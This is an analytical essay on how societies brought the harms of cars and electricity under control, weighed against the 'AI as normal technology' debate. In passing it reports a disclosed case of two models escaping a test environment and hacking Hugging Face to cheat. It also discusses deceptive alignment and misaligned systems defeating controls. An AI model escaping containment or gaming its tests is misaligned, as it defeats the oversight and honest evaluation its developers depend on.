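# How societies adapted to the harms of cars, electricity, aviation and the internet, and what this shows about AI

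## What does the normal-technology view say about how harms are brought under control?

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy and keep finding new uses for. Electricity is the standard example. It first spread through lighting and later powered factory machines, refrigerators and computers. The internet is another. These technologies, and narrower ones such as the car and the aeroplane, have also killed, injured or cheated many people, and societies have responded with laws, engineering standards, inspections, insurance and changed habits. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) find this history reassuring. They respond to warnings that AI could end in catastrophe by arguing that its harms will grow visibly and that institutions will adjust as they did before.

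Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a simple version of this reply in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (July 2023). He recalled that the first car crash came soon after the first cars, and that people responded with speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and drink-driving laws rather than a ban. Gates wrote that the best reason to think AI's risks are manageable is that "we have done it before". He limited this claim to current and near-term risks, and expressly set aside AI that could learn any subject or task.

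Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, developed the fuller version of the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay gave the view its name and argues that people should understand and govern AI as they have earlier powerful general-purpose technologies. In their sense, "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They contrast this view with the picture of AI as a coming superintelligence, a system far more capable than people that might escape human control. They present their account as the median outcome rather than a certainty, and as a recommendation as much as a forecast.

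### The argument on safety

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly with deployment, not development. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the building of products, the decision of a person or firm to adopt a product, and diffusion, the spread of a technology through use by people and organisations. A more capable model changes little until someone builds it into a product and others rearrange their work around it, and regulators, firms and users have a chance to step in at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less than many others about the pace of progress in the laboratories.

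An incident from the summer of 2026 fits this starting point badly. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The intrusion reached another firm during development, not through a product that customers had adopted. One could count running a model in a test as a kind of use, but "deployment" would then have to cover what developers do with their own models in-house, where the brakes that Narayanan and Kapoor go on to describe are weakest.

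"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that the most dangerous uses will spread slowest. Earlier work by the same researchers listed about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will suffer maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern AI methods. Organisations have reason to be careful. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone had already spotted the problem. Regulation of medical devices and other high-risk products slows adoption further.

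*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, argues that this evidence concerns the wrong adopters, because the boldest users set the pace, not hospital procurement committees. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) draws on a different survey, in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks like transcribing notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures plainly measure different things, and both are old by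 the standards of AI. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot's mistake reached a patient, which is the evidence a safety argument needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system has to prove reliable in minor tasks before an organisation lets it make consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of anything important. The most obvious way a system could pass these early trials and still be dangerous is deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well under test and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem, arguing that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception in other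 AI systems.

The filter also depends on owners acting on the failures they see. Alexander and his colleagues point to the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 declared itself "MechaHitler" on a major social network. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The episode shows that a spectacular public failure need not hold a product back for long. It does not show that the filter fails where the stakes are high, such as in running a hospital.

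"AI as Normal Technology" argues that regulation can stop companies from competing at the expense of safety. American garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mine owners and early aviation companies all did so, because customers and workers could not easily judge the danger and suffered most of the harm. Inspection, liability and certification made the firms bear the consequences, and then, in the essay's words, "the race goes away". The essay finds the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, Cruise was aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay treats the link between safety and success as causal. With so few companies, the correlation is only suggestive, though Cruise's lost licence shows one way that poor safety can hurt a company.

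Resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm, absorb it and recover from it, has to deal with whatever gets past all this. Most of the work is done before harm occurs, through early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI themselves. The authors want the main defences to be downstream of the model, such as filters and safer browsers against fraudulent email, and control over materials and equipment against biological weapons. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, because it creates single points of failure. Gates, in 2023, had admired the nuclear nonproliferation regime and suggested a similar global body for AI. Protection against deliberate misuse depends almost entirely on resilience, since an attacker need not wait for any organisation to adopt anything. The two authors acknowledge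 this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which also faults governments for neglecting resilience.

### Four premises

The appeal to history, as distinct from the rest of the argument, needs four premises:

1. The harms of a new technology begin small and visible.
2. Institutions respond to them.
3. The response comes before the damage is irrecoverable, meaning before it destroys the society's ability to respond and recover.
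4. AI belongs with the technologies for which the first three were true.

In 2023, Gates came close to asserting all four claims about the limited risks he was discussing. Narayanan and Kapoor claim less, which matters when testing their view against the historical record.

On the first premise, they claim only that failures in minor uses will come early enough to stop a system from being promoted to more important ones, not that societies foresee harms. In their guide, they call unpredictable social effects a hallmark of powerful technologies from automobiles to social media. Their example is the delusions that some people developed in long exchanges with flattering chatbots, which surprised most observers. An unforeseen harm can still be easy to spot once it arrives, but people are slower to recognise what they were not looking for. Much therefore depends on precursors, meaning smaller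 accidents, near misses or attacks that show how a larger one could happen.

They do state the second premise, but they make an exception for social media and exclude military AI. Market pressure did not make social media safe, competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow. They say this is because investigators can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, whereas researchers still dispute what a content feed does to its users. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The AI Futures Project objects that military rivalry is central to any arms race and that armed forces now depend on civilian AI companies. If that is right, leaving out military AI means ignoring the pressure most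 likely to keep a government from regulating those companies.

Neither the 2025 essay nor the guide asserts the third premise. Others take the phrase "normal technology" to imply it, and the phrase must imply it to answer a warning of catastrophe. The authors argue instead that catastrophe is unlikely because people and organisations will keep control of AI. They admit that a company might grow so powerful that its carelessness could "take down civilization with it", and propose resilience and decentralisation as the remedy. The third premise holds if the adaptation lag is shorter than the time the harm needs to grow past recovery. The adaptation lag is the time from the first recognised harm (or from wide use, where recognition came late) to a measure that substantially reduced it. History can supply figures for the lag, but not for the time a harm needs to grow past recovery, because no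 past technology's harms reached that point.

Narayanan and Kapoor state the fourth premise openly as an assumption: AI is similar enough to past technologies that established patterns should apply unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. The journalist Derek Thompson, writing in 2026, also reads them as expecting AI's effects to fit "inside the grooves dug by previous generations of technology". Yet in the same essay they reject numerical estimates of AI risk, partly because it has no useful reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to predict the new one. These positions are compatible if one uses history to identify a mechanism, such as the slowness with which factories reorganised themselves around electric motors, but not if one uses it to estimate a success rate. The argument that AI will probably turn out well because cars and electricity did relies on a reference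 class that Narayanan and Kapoor say does not exist.

Gates himself has dropped the analogy. By January 2025, according to investingLive's *Bill Gates says prior macro-economic analogies don't apply to AI* (2025), he was telling *Wired* that the good outcome of past revolutions "is no guide for this one". His reasons, given in *Guest essay* (abridged from a long piece of August 2026), are that no earlier technology could spread so quickly, or think and move like a human. He is thinking mainly of jobs, and his change of mind is not evidence about the history of road safety, but both reasons bear directly on the fourth premise.

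### Speculative risk and the single attempt

Most of the disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about how to respond to a danger that has not yet appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against the intent of its developers or users with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that we do not know whether its true probability is zero, and that further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. They say nuclear war is different because the uncertainty lies in how events will unfold, and more research now will not remove much of it.

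The AI Futures Project first disputes the distinction, arguing that forecasts of nuclear war are hardly objective. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put the probability of each catastrophe at either 0% or 100%. People have only partial evidence about both, though they have more about nuclear war.

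Alexander and his colleagues then argue that the distinction would be a bad guide even if it were sound. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the curve, while "base-raters" trusted that the world seldom changes fast and thought the very bad scenarios unlikely. The base-raters' method was respectable, but they were wrong. Alexander and his colleagues concede that one could pick a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and they ask only that people not treat deep uncertainty as safety. That seems right, but it only partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Alexander and his colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring the advice to neglect speculative risks, since the essay never gives it explicitly, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to build defences now and be ready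 to change course. The two sides still disagree about whether research will settle the question before the danger arrives, and nobody has shown that a misaligned AI would give years of notice, as an asteroid does.

The reply ends with the wish to be ready for a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". Its reasoning is that a misaligned system much more capable than its overseers could defeat the controls that work on weaker systems and leave nobody able to try again. This is the simplest form of the objection to trial and error, and it depends on such systems being possible, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

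In November 2025 the two sides nevertheless published eleven points of agreement in Asterisk, under the title *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted the article and the others revised it. They define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all". They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that developers should submit to independent audits.

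That makes the fourth premise conditional for everyone involved. They disagree about whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory soon, or only through long interaction with the real world, which would slow it down. The guide had already acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves in a self-reinforcing loop. The last of the eleven points, which Narayanan and Kapoor signed, is that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the speed of development matters little until deployment.

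### Harms that experience does not correct

Learning from experience works when people notice a harm, trace it to its cause, and can still repair the damage or at least prevent the next case. Four kinds of harm interfere with this, and one event can fit several. The examples here are invented.

Latent harm is harm that a technology is already doing, or a flaw it already has, that nobody recognises until the technology is in wide use. For example, a floor varnish might damage children's lungs but cause no symptoms for twenty years. By the time doctors traced the illness to the varnish, it could be on the floor of every school in the country. Even if the makers had started small, they would not have discovered the harm before expanding, because no symptoms would have appeared yet.

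Irreversible harm is damage that nobody can repair within a human lifetime, even after removing its cause. Suppose a mining chemical seeps into the groundwater of one valley and stays there for three hundred years. The government bans it within months of the first poisoned well. People have learned from the mistake and other valleys are safe, but this one has lost its water for ten generations. A correction can stop this kind of loss from growing but can't undo it, so every error has permanent effects and a slow response does far more harm than usual.

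Irrecoverable harm is a stronger condition, because the damage destroys the society's ability to respond and recover. Suppose an isolated island depends on a single grain crop, and every farmer switches to a new strain in the same year. A blight kills the crop and ruins the stored seed, and after two winters the island has no government, no laboratory and almost no farmers. The remaining farmers may know the cause, but no institution is left to act on it.

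Harm is concentrated when a large share of it falls in one event or a few events. Suppose a dam above a city has a one in a hundred chance each year of a collapse that would kill 50,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths a year. Yet the chance of fifty years without a collapse is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so an inspector who checked the dam's record over that period would probably find no deaths. Yearly casualty figures work well for a danger that kills a few people every day, but they are nearly useless here. The warning has to come from precursors, such as a crack in the wall or the failure of a smaller dam of the same design, and someone has to act on it before the dam collapses.

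## How were road deaths reduced, and how much did regulation contribute?

Unlike the dam above the city, cars kill a few people at a time, every day, in crashes that police, doctors and insurers can examine. Crashes had killed 2.8 million Americans by the early 1990s, more than twice as many as all the country's wars since 1775, according to *Motor Vehicle Injury Prevention*, a paper from the US Centers for Disease Control. Cars also cause harm through leaded petrol, tyre chemicals, carbon dioxide and the layout of roads, but Gates had crashes in mind when he wrote that people had done this before.

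The US road death rate per mile driven is now about a fourteenth of what it was in 1930. Licences, better roads, better cars and better hospitals all helped, but researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

### From the driver to the car

For the first half of the twentieth century, most American safety officials blamed crashes on careless drivers and responded by licensing, teaching and fining them. Even in the mid-1960s, people assumed that safety did not sell and that bad driving could not be corrected, according to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), a history of car regulation by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst.

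Researchers who studied injuries rather than crashes took the different view that a driver could survive a mistake if the manufacturer had planned for it. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an aeroplane crash as a trainee pilot, published a study of people who had lived through falls of fifty feet or more. He concluded that the body can withstand great force if something spreads the force out. In the 1950s his group at Cornell University collected records of car crashes and traced deaths to particular parts of the car, such as doors that flew open and steering columns that crushed the driver's chest.

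Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, brought this research to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which accused car makers of putting styling and cost ahead of survival. General Motors had private detectives investigate him, and its president apologised before a Senate committee in March 1966. That September Congress passed two acts, one on vehicles and one on roads and state safety programmes. They led to the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its first director, William Haddon, was a public-health physician. According to CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, he treated crashes like a disease and looked for ways to change the person, the vehicle and the road before, during and after a crash.

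The first US federal vehicle standards took effect on 1 January 1968 and included a requirement for seat belts in new cars. Congress had told regulators to base this first set on existing standards, so much of it required what some manufacturers already did. Getting people to wear the belts took far longer, and in 1981 only about 11% of people wore them.

### Standards, recalls and the courts

To set a safety standard, the agency publishes a performance requirement and a test, and from a specified date manufacturers may not sell new vehicles that fail it. The 1966 act required standards to be practicable, use objective terms and meet a need for safety. Since a standard normally leaves older cars alone, its benefits arrive slowly. Mashaw and Harfst estimated that significant benefits take six to eight years to appear, and that it takes decades for every car on the road to comply.

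When a part fails in cars already on the road, the manufacturer has to recall them, which means notifying the owners and, since 1974, repairing the defect free of charge. The agency need not show that anyone was hurt; in the 1970s the courts accepted more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part as enough. A recall brings a car up to the level of safety its maker intended but does not raise that level. It also addresses a small part of the problem, since a federal survey in 2008 traced only 2.4% of crashes to the condition of the vehicle.

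Congress expected NHTSA to rely mainly on safety standards and added recalls almost as an afterthought. Mashaw and Harfst argue that court decisions led the agency to rely on recalls instead. Manufacturers could challenge a standard before anyone had tried to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten such cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which was hard to provide because the agency was trying to force the adoption of technologies that few cars had. In the same years, it won several important recall cases. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80, and by the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing important new standards.

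Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes this account. He told Congress in 2013 that NHTSA had continued to issue a substantial body of rules and that recalls did not increase after its defeats in court. By his own count, however, the agency published an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–76 and only 19 in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst answer that few of the later rules had any measurable effect. Seven standards dating from the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5% of the lives that NHTSA credited its standards with saving in 2002. Counting lives saved is a better test than counting documents, though the 97.5% figure somewhat understates the later work because one of the seven, the standard on belts, came to cover airbags as well.

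The dispute over that standard lasted more than twenty years. NHTSA wanted "passive" restraints, such as airbags, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. In 1972 a court threw out most of the rule because it found the test not objective enough. It left in place an alternative, the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the occupants had buckled up. Safety advocates thought interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year. Drivers hated them, and in 1974 Congress prohibited the agency from requiring interlocks or any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

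The Reagan administration withdrew the passive-restraint rule in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal two years later. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, brought the rule back, but it would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. Car makers, who had resisted airbags for years, now had a reason to lobby for belt laws. New York passed the first in 1984 and most other states followed. A federal rule on car design thus helped to produce state laws aimed at drivers. By 1997, the CDC reports, 68% of occupants wore belts. Airbags spread in the 1990s, after Congress required them in 1991.

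### Counting the people who did not die

The most complete estimate, from NHTSA statistician Kahane (2015) in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, is that these devices saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

Kahane worked backwards from recorded deaths. For example, if 381 belted drivers died in frontal collisions in cars from 1999, which had airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns, he could calculate how many would have died without these devices and belts. Earlier evaluations had found that airbags cut a belted driver's risk of death in such crashes by 25.3%, so without airbags there would have been 381 ÷ (1 − 0.253), or 510, deaths. Belts cut the risk by 42%, so without them too there would have been 879. The newer steering column cut the risk by 12.1% compared with the rigid column of 1960, so with the old column as well there would have been 1,000. In this example,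 the three devices therefore saved 619 people. Kahane made this kind of calculation for deaths in the federal crash database, which starts in 1975, and extended the model back to 1960.

Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, or 54%. Energy-absorbing steering columns come next with 79,989, and frontal airbags saved 42,856. The calculation removes the devices one at a time, and a different order would change these shares but not the total.

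The estimate leaves out the effects of safer roads, campaigns against drink-driving, better emergency medicine and motorcycle helmets, as well as all nonfatal injuries. It also leaves out devices too new for NHTSA to have evaluated, because a statistical evaluation needs many crashes of cars with the device and many of cars without it. The United States had enough crashes for such evaluations, and they killed tens of thousands of people a year.

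Kahane calls it "a leap of faith" to infer the existence of survivors whom nobody can identify. He also assumes that people would have driven the same distances in the same way without the devices. He concedes that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits.

His total is also hard to use for judging regulation, because it counts lives that technologies saved whether or not a rule required them. Mashaw and Harfst looked at the 2004 version of the study, which estimated 328,551 lives saved up to 2002. Manufacturers had introduced all eighteen of the study's life-saving technologies for cars before the relevant standard required them, and fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when the standard took effect. Yet NHTSA attributed only 44,483 of those lives to voluntary improvements. Some manufacturers may have moved early because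 they saw a rule coming, and a rule also brings a technology to cheap models that would otherwise have gone without it. Nobody knows how many of the 613,501 people would have died if Congress had done nothing in 1966, but the number is surely well below the total.

The clearest effect of law in Kahane's series came from state laws that prompted millions of people to use seat belts that had been in their cars for years. These laws were the main reason his estimate of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988.

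The share of the overall improvement credited to vehicles depends partly on how it is calculated. Between 1960 and 2012 the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction to vehicle technology, including greater use of seat belts, and a 57% reduction to everything else. Together these leave 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19%, of the 1960 rate. Mashaw and Harfst, working from the earlier version of Kahane's study, say that nearly three quarters of the fall had nothing to do with the technologies. They give the other factors their full effect on the high rate of the 1960s and credit the technologies only with what remains. Subtracting in the opposite order would give technology the larger share. It seems fairer to treat the two alike, which gives each about half of the improvement to 2012.

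### Did the rate fall faster before regulation?

Comparing the trend before and after the 1966 acts is a simpler way to judge them. The first three mileage rates below come from CDC and the last from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The rates per person are rough conversions using mileage, deaths and population.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Average yearly fall since the previous date | Deaths per 100,000 people |
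|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 15.6 | | about 26 |
| 1960 | 5.1 | 3.7% | about 21 |
| 1990 | 2.1 | 2.9% | about 18 |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 1.8% | about 11 |

Deaths per mile fell faster in the thirty years before federal vehicle standards than they have since. The yearly falls are compound rates, so the figure for 1930 to 1960 is 1 − (5.1 ÷ 15.6)^(1/30), or 3.7%.

This is weak evidence against regulation, because there are good reasons to doubt that the earlier trend would have continued. The years before 1960 brought closed steel bodies, hydraulic brakes, safety glass and better roads, most of which a country can introduce only once. States and cities were also regulating driving during that period by licensing drivers and enforcing traffic laws. The decline had stopped by the time Congress acted. CDC says the death rate had risen for five years running before 1966, and Kahane's figures show deaths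 in cars and light trucks climbing from 28,183 in 1960 to 39,130 in 1966.

The dates in the table are also poorly suited to judging the standards. By Kahane's index, the average vehicle on the road in 1975 was still less than 10% safer than one from 1955, because so many old cars remained in use and so few people wore belts. Most of the fall in deaths per mile between 1960 and the early 1980s had other causes, including new interstate highways and baby boomers ageing out of their most dangerous driving years. From 1983 to 2012, however, the vehicle index fell from 87 to 44, while the index for everything else fell only from 51 to 43. Measured proportionally, vehicles and belts account for about four fifths of the improvement in those years.

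The low figure for the most recent period combines two different trends. The rate was still falling by about 2.7% a year until 2014, when it reached 1.08. It then rose to 1.38 in 2021 and has only now fallen back to 1.10. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, likewise find an average fall of about 3% a year from 1920 to 2010 and no improvement since. Crediting regulators with the long decline leaves unexplained why it stopped while the standards stayed in force.

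Deaths per person followed a different pattern, falling by well under 1% a year in each of the first two periods and by about 1.5% a year after 1990. Americans used much of the earlier gain in safety to drive further. Between 1965 and 1990 alone, the distance they drove each year more than doubled.

Much of the dispute over whether the US record is a success comes from the choice of measure. In 1999 CDC listed motor-vehicle safety among the century's great public-health achievements, citing a 90% fall in deaths per mile since 1925. Critics in the field of injury prevention called the record a failure because more than 41,000 people died in 1998, the yearly number had not fallen since 1991, and even the rate per mile had barely moved. CDC dates the start of systematic safety work to the 1960s, but the rate had already dropped from 18 to about 5 by then, so that work cannot explain the earlier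 fall. The critics' focus on yearly deaths is harsh, because a constant number of deaths does reflect some progress when the population is growing and driving more each year. Deaths per person seem the fairest single measure of whether a society has a harm under control. On that measure, the United States did fairly poorly for sixty years and rather better afterwards.

### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

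In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman made the more radical argument that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He was writing about the first federal requirements, which Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists as belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman reasoned that people accept some danger in exchange for getting places faster, so they drive less carefully when a crash is less likely to kill them. His data suggested that the devices saved some people inside cars but that more pedestrians died, leaving the overall death rate unchanged, and that non-fatal accidents increased.

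Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to both the theory and the data. Peltzman had combined deaths with different causes, including deaths on motorcycles, which the car standards did not cover. When Robertson separated these and dropped some of Peltzman's proxy measures, he found that regulation had reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving in regulated cars.

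Later tests mostly went against Peltzman. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offsetting but judged that the engineering effects were much larger. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

State belt laws allowed a better test because states adopted them at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths, but by significantly less than NHTSA estimated, and found no significant support for offsetting. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated that analysis and extended the data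 to 2019. It found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. Weaker laws, which police could enforce only after stopping a driver for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in most versions of the analysis, but they did in a few, mainly those that gave populous states more weight, so some offsetting remains possible.

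A 5% to 9% reduction is worth having, but it is much less than the 13% to 46% that CDC reported in 1999 for the same kind of law. It is also smaller than Kahane's figures might suggest. They imply that vehicle safety and belt use together made people in vehicles about 13% less likely to die in 1988 than in 1984. That comparison is loose, because the 13% reflects newer cars and national campaigns as well as laws.

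Maheshri and Winston offer one reason to expect estimates like Kahane's to be too high. Researchers who use police reports see only the drivers who crashed. If belts make people drive more boldly, some will crash who would otherwise have got home safely, and comparing belted with unbelted people in crashed cars cannot reveal those extra crashes. NHTSA's evaluations, which supply the percentages in Kahane's model, rely heavily on such comparisons. Maheshri and Winston call such flaws fatal, but there is still good evidence that belts save lives. Studies of state belt laws use total deaths, which include any caused by bolder driving, and still find that fewer people die. For belts, this contradicts Peltzman's claim that drivers cancel the entire gain. The flaws are still a good reason to treat Kahane's figure of 613,501 as rough and probably too high.

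### Countries that did better

Deaths per mile fell in other countries too. In twelve industrialised countries, they fell by between 4% and 10% a year from the late 1960s to the late 1980s, according to Science Serving Society. More recently, *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths* (Naumann, West and colleagues, 2025) found that American deaths per person rose by 22.5% between 2013 and 2022, while the median change in 27 other high-income countries was a fall of 19.4%. South Korea, which began the period at nearly the American level, cut its rate by almost half. Rates also rose in a few other countries, including the Netherlands and New Zealand.

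By 2022 the United States had 12.76 road deaths per 100,000 people, against a median of 4.12 in the other countries and 2.17 in Sweden. At the median rate, about 29,000 fewer Americans would have died that year, slightly more than the number of lives Kahane estimates all vehicle safety technology saved in 2012. Americans drive more than most, which explains part of the gap but does not easily explain why it widened.

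Pedestrians fared worst, with their death rate rising by half. Naumann and colleagues point to fast, wide roads lined with shops, and to the growing size of vehicles. SUVs, vans and pickup trucks made up 79% of new sales and leases in 2022, and a pedestrian hit by an SUV or pickup is 50% to 100% more likely to die than one hit by a car. American vehicle rules had concentrated on protecting the people inside. Of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's estimate, only about 2,900 were those of people who were not in cars or light trucks.

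Sweden's Vision Zero programme starts from a different premise, that human error is inevitable and no death is acceptable, as *Increases in United States life expectancy through reductions in injury-related death* describes. It therefore combines vehicles, roads and traffic laws into several layers of protection. Haddon had reasoned similarly in the 1960s, and the US government formally adopted a version of this approach in 2022. American road deaths have since fallen for fifteen quarters in a row, to an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to NHTSA. However, the fall began from unusually high numbers during the pandemic and has so far only brought the total back to about its 2019 level.

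The World Health Organization's 2023 report put road deaths worldwide at about 1.19 million a year, down from 1.35 million in its 2018 report. About nine in ten of these deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have only some 60% of the vehicles, according to *Profile of Mortal Injuries in Vehicular Accidents*. Belts, helmets and safer road designs were available long before many of these countries acquired most of their cars, but that was not enough to stop the risk of dying on the road from rising. *Policies and programs for road safety in developing India* attributes the rise in most developing countries, over the quarter-century it covers, to the number of vehicles per person growing faster than deaths per vehicle fell.

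## How was electricity made safe to use?

Electricity, like the car, first killed people one or two at a time, through shocks and fires. A different danger grew as power companies joined their networks together, until a fault in one place could leave tens of millions of people without power. Societies have controlled shock and fire far better than they have controlled blackouts. (The smoke from power stations and the PCBs in transformers did harm of other kinds.)

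Writers who compare AI with electricity are often discussing productivity rather than danger. They cite the economic historian Paul David, who asked in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why electric power took about forty years to make American factories much more productive. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but the big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had reorganised factories that were originally laid out around a single steam engine and its belts. David measured how long the benefits took to arrive, which doesn't show how quickly people brought the harm under control.

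### The wires over New York

In the 1880s, New York's lighting companies hung high-voltage wires for arc street lamps among the telegraph and telephone wires. A telegraph wire that sagged onto a lighting wire could kill anyone who touched it. A state law of 1884 ordered the companies to bury their wires, as Edison's company already did, but others resisted. According to h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks*, Westinghouse objected to the cost, and Jay Gould, who owned Western Union, argued that the city's rules were unconstitutional. The courts sided with the city, and in spring 1889 Mayor Hugh Grant began taking down wires.

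On 11 October 1889, John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, touched a live wire above the corner of Chambers and Centre Streets in New York. A history from CUNY says his body hung there for more than an hour in front of thousands of people. Another lineman, Charles Erdmann, had died three days earlier, and the Worcester Spy reported that electric light wires were killing two or three men a week. According to History News Network, Mayor Grant ordered the companies to shut off all their high-voltage alternating-current arc lights and to remove or repair the overhead wires.

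Some of the alarm served commercial interests. Edison sold low-voltage direct current, while the arc lamps ran on his rivals' alternating current. The journalist Joseph Ignatius Constantine Clarke, who had watched Feeks die, wrote to Edison that the killing would make Edison's views "most opportune". But the danger was real, and the law already required a known remedy. New York's lamps still burned for another five years, until Feeks died in front of a crowd.

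### Insurers and the wiring code

Insurers paid for much of the damage from electrical fires, so they sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year they funded a small testing laboratory for him, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Its engineers overload, heat and otherwise stress samples of products, then publish a list of the products that pass. Insurers and building inspectors can then require listed equipment.

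Several rival sets of wiring rules were in use by the mid-1890s. In 1897 insurers, engineers, architects and others merged them into the first National Electrical Code, which sets rules such as how thick a wire must be for the current it carries. A private association publishes the code, states and cities adopt it as law, and local inspectors check new wiring against it.

Most of the country's household wiring went in after the code existed, since only a few per cent of American homes had electricity in 1897. Insurers could also act quickly, by raising a premium or refusing cover without waiting for a legislature. But they cared mainly about property. Linemen referred to one type of "underwriters' wire" as "undertakers' wire", because the version insurers had approved resisted fire but gave little protection from shock.

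Electricity still killed more people at home through fire than through shock. Around 1990, faulty or misused electrical equipment started 160,000 American home fires a year, which killed about 900 people, according to *Consumers Can Prevent Home Electrical Fires*, a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. About 300 people a year died of electric shock in or around their homes.

### Ground-fault interrupters

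An ordinary fuse or circuit breaker protects wiring but not people, because it cuts the power only when a household circuit carries more than a set limit, such as 15 amps, and a tenth of an amp through the chest can kill. In 1961 Charles Dalziel, a Berkeley engineer who had studied how much current the body can stand, invented the ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) to protect people from these smaller currents.

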